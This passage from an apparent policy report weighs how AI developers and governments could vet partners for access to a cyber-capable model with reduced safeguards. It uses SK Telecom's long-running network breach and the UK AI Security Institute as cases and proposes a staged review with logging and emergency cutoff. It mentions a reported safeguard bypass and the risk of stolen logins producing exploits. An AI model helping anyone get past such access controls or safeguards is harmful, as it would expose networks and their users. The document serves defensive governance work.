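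No Chinese owner appears at either layer. Overseas institutions held 22.8 percent of SK Inc., but the page doesn't name them. A reviewer should ask for the names of the largest, though a hidden Chinese investor could outvote the Chey group only if many of these institutions voted together.

For Beijing to use SK Group's factories in China as leverage, the Chey family would have to give in to the pressure, and someone at SK Telecom would have to carry out the order using the Mythos account. The public evidence shows only that the group has a lot to lose in China. The group also has reason to resist, because it would lose a great deal if American customers stopped trusting it. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's controversy* notes that SK hynix is one of the largest suppliers of chips for AI hardware. On the public record, the threat looks low.

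### The 2025 breach

SK Telecom's own security is a bigger concern. Attackers entered its network on August 6, 2021, and stayed for more than three and a half years. In April 2025 they took 9.82 gigabytes of SIM card data covering almost every subscriber.

The official investigation, as described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025), found that a server connected to the internet held unencrypted login details for other machines. The attackers used these to reach the core system that authenticates voice calls, where they installed BPFDoor, a hidden program that lets an outsider get past normal logins and network monitoring. Security experts had been warning about it since 2022, according to The Korea Times (2025).

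SK Telecom missed a good chance to catch the attackers in February 2022, when a server restarted abnormally. The company handled the problem internally without reporting it, and staff checked only one of the server's six logs. A vice minister said staff could have learned from the other five that the attackers had already compromised the core system.

Investigators found 33 types of malware on 28 of the company's 42,605 servers. The 28 included the servers with the subscriber data. There were no logs for two and a half years, so nobody can rule out an earlier leak.

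South Korea's privacy regulator fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won, about $97 million. Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion KRW* (2025) reports that this was the regulator's largest fine ever and that the company had neglected basic security updates. Claims Journal's *Korea’s Cyber Regulator Slaps Hefty Fine on SK Telecom* (2025) quotes the regulator as finding "significant weaknesses across the board". In January 2026 the company sued to overturn the fine (The Korea Times' *SK Telecom files lawsuit to revoke record $91 mil. fine* (2026)). A reviewer should ask whether the company disputes the findings or only the amount.

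Two things count in SK Telecom's favor. First, it was not unusually careless for a Korean carrier. Its biggest rival, KT, had 103 types of malware on 94 servers, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Liable for Penalty Fee Waiver Due to Security Lapses*. KT, however, encrypted the SIM authentication keys that SK Telecom left unencrypted. Second, the breach hurt SK Telecom badly enough to give it a strong reason to improve. Asia Business Daily's *Operating Profit Plunges 41% Last Year Due to Hacking Fallout* reports that the company canceled its year-end dividend.

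The investigators recommended that SKT check every system for weaknesses at least once a quarter and have its security chief report directly to the chief executive (Asia Business Daily's *Government: "SKT Negligent in USIM Leak Incident"*). The science ministry planned to check SKT's progress in November or December 2025. The result of that check would be more useful for a decision in June 2026 than the history of the breach.

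### What Mythos access would add

As a Glasswing partner, SK Telecom could send queries to a model with reduced cyber safeguards but couldn't copy its parameters. Its engineers could use the model to look for flaws in the software that runs a phone network for 23 million people, and could ask it for working exploits. A thief with one of their logins could do the same to anyone's software until Anthropic noticed. A stolen login is the most realistic danger, because SK Telecom had kept login details unencrypted on a server connected to the internet.

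The breach is also a good argument for admitting the company. A carrier that failed to notice intruders for years needs more help finding its weaknesses than a well-defended one does, and excluding it would leave its subscribers exposed.

Four facts could change the result:

| What a reviewer would need to know | Answer that favors access | Answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did US officials suspect ties to China? | They inferred it from SK Group's factories there | Intelligence shows pressure on someone who would use the account |
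| Who attacked the network in 2021? | A criminal group | A state service that still knows its way around |
| Did the company pass the ministry's check? | It fixed the main weaknesses | Important repairs were late |
| Who would hold the logins? | A small team on separate computers | Many employees or outside contractors |

These answers can greatly affect whether access makes sense under the rule p × H < (1 − p) × B, where p is the chance that someone hostile gets to use the account, H is the harm if they do, and B is the benefit if they don't. If p is 5 percent, access makes sense as long as the harm would be less than 19 times the benefit. If separate computers and hardware keys reduce p to 1 percent, the limit rises to 99 times the benefit.

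On the public facts alone, SK Telecom should get limited access first. It could start with a security product that runs the model in the background and returns only patches. A small team could get direct access once an outside tester had confirmed the repairs. Secret intelligence might justify refusing the company altogether. But SK Telecom had reportedly not begun active use of Mythos when it lost access, so a short delay would have done little harm. Officials could have suspended the account, told the company what they could about their concern, and waited a few days for an answer.

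### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so a foreign state controls it, but the US schemes would each treat it differently. The FCC's laboratory rule would not exclude it, because Britain is not a foreign adversary. The June order barred all foreign organizations, including the institute. DCSA would keep a foreign owner away from a contractor's classified work, but keeping the British government away from the institute's findings would defeat the institute's purpose.

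Britain has capable intelligence services, so it could do serious harm with a powerful model. But CFIUS also requires credible evidence of risk. Britain is a close US ally, and none of the public cases involves the institute misusing its access. The threat is therefore low, even though a foreign government fully controls the institute.

Its interests could still differ from a developer's. A British intelligence agency might want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret and exploit it. A reviewer should ask the institute, as Microsoft asks its partners, whether it has to pass what it learns to anyone else. An agreement between the two governments could specify which agencies may see the results and require the institute to report flaws to whoever can fix them.

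The vulnerability is greater than in SK Telecom's case because the institute sees more, including developers' safety filters and lists of known weaknesses. Anyone who stole this material could learn to get around the safeguards on a model with millions of users. The institute should therefore have to pass a stricter security test than a phone company that only sends queries, and it should do its most sensitive work on the developer's systems.

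Excluding the institute would also do more harm, because developers would have trouble replacing the amount of testing it does. Its US counterpart has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, roughly a tenth of what the institute spends, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

The institute should get deep access, while SK Telecom should start with very little. A test based on the percentage of foreign state ownership would favor SK Telecom instead, because South Korea's state pension fund owns less than a tenth of the company, while the British government controls all of the institute.

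South Korea is also a US ally, and its officials could fairly object if reviewers trusted British bodies automatically but required Korean ones to prove they could be trusted. Reviewers have to base any difference in how they treat the two applicants on the applicants' security and the work they want to do. A British phone company with the same history of intrusions should start with the same limited access.

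### What carries over

Layered ownership disclosure works well. For SK Telecom, two public documents were enough to identify the people at the top. A private company or a fund would have to supply the same information itself, including, for a fund, who can dismiss its manager. The cost is small, judging by the FCC's estimate for laboratories. Applicants should also have to state on the form where they operate and what they must report to the authorities there.

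Reviewers should also assess threat and vulnerability separately. SK Telecom's breach is strong evidence about its defenses but no evidence of loyalty to China. If reviewers combined the two into a single score, a careless company could look disloyal, and a well-defended company under hostile control could look acceptable. The remedies also differ, since a company can fix a weakness such as unencrypted passwords in a month but can't change what a foreign government wants from its owners.

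Graded conditions give reviewers options between full access and refusal. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology policy group, proposes such a scale for dangerous models. A narrow bypass of the safeguards would require a patch and monitoring, while only an acute threat would lead to an emergency order. For partners, the lowest step could be receiving patches without direct access to the model, followed by queries with safeguards on and then queries with some safeguards removed. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, examines seven US security schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It likewise recommends matching requirements to an organization's risk and ability to comply.

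Advance clearance is even more useful for model access than for investment. A hospital network's owners and security will be much the same whichever model comes out next, so a reviewer can check them before the model is available. An AI clearance program should drop the planned CFIUS program's requirement that applicants have filed before, since many good defenders will be applying for the first time.

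Team Telecom can reopen a case when circumstances change, and the same practice applies to reviews of model access. For example, SK Telecom has declined to comment on whether it will sell its stake in Anthropic. If it sells, a reviewer who counted the stake in the company's favor should review the company again.

### What fails, and the best replies

The older reviews take months, while companies decide on access to a new model in days. CFIUS handled 347 cases in 2025. At that rate, reviewing the 150 organizations that joined Glasswing in June would have taken 158 days, even if CFIUS had done nothing else. That could have used up most of the head start the program was meant to give defenders.

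The delay would be much shorter if reviewers concentrated on the difficult cases and did most of the work in advance. Suppose a full review takes 20 days of one person's work, a basic check takes two, and confirming that nothing has changed since an earlier check takes half a day. A team of 30 people could then process 150 applicants as follows:

| Approach | Days of work | Time for 30 reviewers |
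|---|---|---|
| Full review for everyone | 150 × 20 = 3,000 | 100 working days |
| Basic check for 135, full review for 15 | 135 × 2 + 15 × 20 = 570 | 19 working days |
| 120 cleared in advance, basic check for 27, full review for 3 | 120 × 0.5 + 27 × 2 + 3 × 20 = 174 | About 6 working days |

These times assume that colleagues can share a full review and that applicants answer questions promptly. Team Telecom's experience suggests that many applicants won't. But one slow applicant doesn't have to delay the other 149, and it can use a lower level of access while it waits.

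Another difficulty is that a partner can't give back what it has learned. Ralls could undo its purchase of the wind farm companies by selling them, but a partner that has used Mythos to find a flaw will still know about it after losing its account.

A developer can cut off access at once, while the forced sale of a company may take months, and by then an investor may have been reading the company's secrets for years. A developer can also limit what a new partner learns by starting with a short trial restricted to a few named users and the partner's own software, and it can record what each partner learned. Just Security recommends logging employees' questions and the model's answers, because a log of opened files misses information that a model generates on request. If a partner turns out to be hostile, the developer can use such a log to see which flaws the partner found and get those patched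 first. None of these measures helps if the partner has a copy of the parameters.

Ownership checks also miss most of the ways access has gone wrong. They would not have stopped the thieves who stole a chatbot's login tokens in 2025, or the reported use of a contractor's account to access Mythos. They don't detect an employee who sells an exploit or address domestic misuse, such as an American company with only American owners using a powerful model to break into journalists' phones.

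Foreign-control reviews already cover some ordinary security risks. Team Telecom asks who can log in to a network from abroad, and CFIUS fined T-Mobile for an ordinary security failure. But companies without foreign owners never face these questions. A developer can ask every applicant about its security, suppliers and staff. Hurel and colleagues list "assume breach" among the principles for safe access, meaning that the developer plans as if an attacker were already inside the partner's network. This assumption would have been correct for SK Telecom, whose network was compromised from 2021 to 2025. To check for domestic misuse, the developer has to look at the applicant's products, customers and logged activity.

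Finally, developers lack classified intelligence, but the government can give them a recommendation without sharing the underlying file, as Just Security proposes for employees. Mitch and colleagues suggest sharing more intelligence with AI developers and giving them more access to government vetting programs.

The June dispute showed how badly this can work without an agreed channel. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass in Fable 5. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Anthropic could have searched its logs for the group but didn't get the chance, and nobody outside the government could correct the suspicion if it was wrong. A recommendation should therefore come with as much unclassified explanation as possible, and someone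 outside the agency with a security clearance should be able to check the rest.

### A staged procedure

The following procedure is this report's own combination of the parts that work. No developer or agency uses it, and its time limits are rough proposals.

| Stage | Who decides | Evidence | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advance file | The developer | Identity, purpose, customers, owners with 5 percent or more at every layer, countries of operation, duties to report flaws, suppliers, an outside security test | 10 working days | A second reviewer, within 5 working days |
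| 2. Foreign-control review, only for flagged applicants | The developer, on a recommendation from government security agencies | The file, intelligence, the applicant's reply | 72 hours for a first answer, 30 days in all | A panel whose members have security clearances, within 10 working days |
| 3. Access to a particular model | The developer | The applicant's task, its threat and vulnerability scores, the model's abilities | 3 working days | The same panel, on the access level and conditions |
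| 4. Trial and continued review | The developer | Logs, the current list of users, changes in ownership or security | After 30 days, then every year and after any important change | The same panel |
| 5. Emergency cutoff | The developer or the government | A specific report of danger | Immediate, with a first check within 72 hours and written findings within 30 days | The panel, then a court |

Most applicants would skip the second stage. The developer would send an applicant there for any of these reasons:

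- A foreign adversary, or an owner under its control, holds at least 10 percent or has power over the applicant in another way.
- The applicant has to report flaws to a government before a patch is public.
- Someone has specific evidence that a foreign state could put pressure on the applicant.
- The applicant wants a model without safeguards or access to its internals.

In the first 72 hours, the agencies would only have to decide whether the applicant could safely start at the lowest level. They would then give the applicant an unclassified summary of their concerns and at least 10 days to reply. If the agencies missed the 30-day limit without requesting their one extension, the developer could grant access at the lowest level. Without this rule, the agencies could block an applicant by never answering.

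The limits on an emergency cutoff come from Rasser's proposal for dangerous models, under which an order lapses if the government misses its deadlines. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough because reviewers would check one specific claim against a model they had already tested. The same reasoning applies to partners, because if officials suspect a company they already have a file on, they can start from its known owners, users and logs.

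Developers could adopt the first, third and fourth stages now by writing them into their contracts. Government agencies could voluntarily advise at the second stage, but making the panel's decisions binding on the government would probably require a law. Enforcement is the weakest part, because the threat of losing access wouldn't deter a spy who already had the exploit. Contracts should therefore also include financial penalties for false statements and late reports, like those CFIUS has for investors. Mitch and colleagues found that security schemes with weak enforcement had more frequent compliance gaps.

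The advance file could burden a small charity or a volunteer software project. A project run by three volunteers has no shareholders to list and no money for an outside security test, although millions of people may use its code. The model's developer could pay for the test or give the project only patches, which would require much less vetting. Developers could also accept each other's files so that organizations wouldn't have to apply to each one separately.

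SK Telecom would have gone through the first stage with a poor security score and no Chinese owner on its form. Once officials raised their suspicions, it would have moved to the second stage and learned roughly what they objected to. If they objected to SK Group's business in China, SK Telecom could have answered with figures showing how little business it does there itself. The UK institute would also have gone to the second stage, because it wants deep access, but it would have done so in advance and probably only once. It could then have kept testing Fable 5's safeguards in June while officials and Anthropic argued about whether the safeguards worked.
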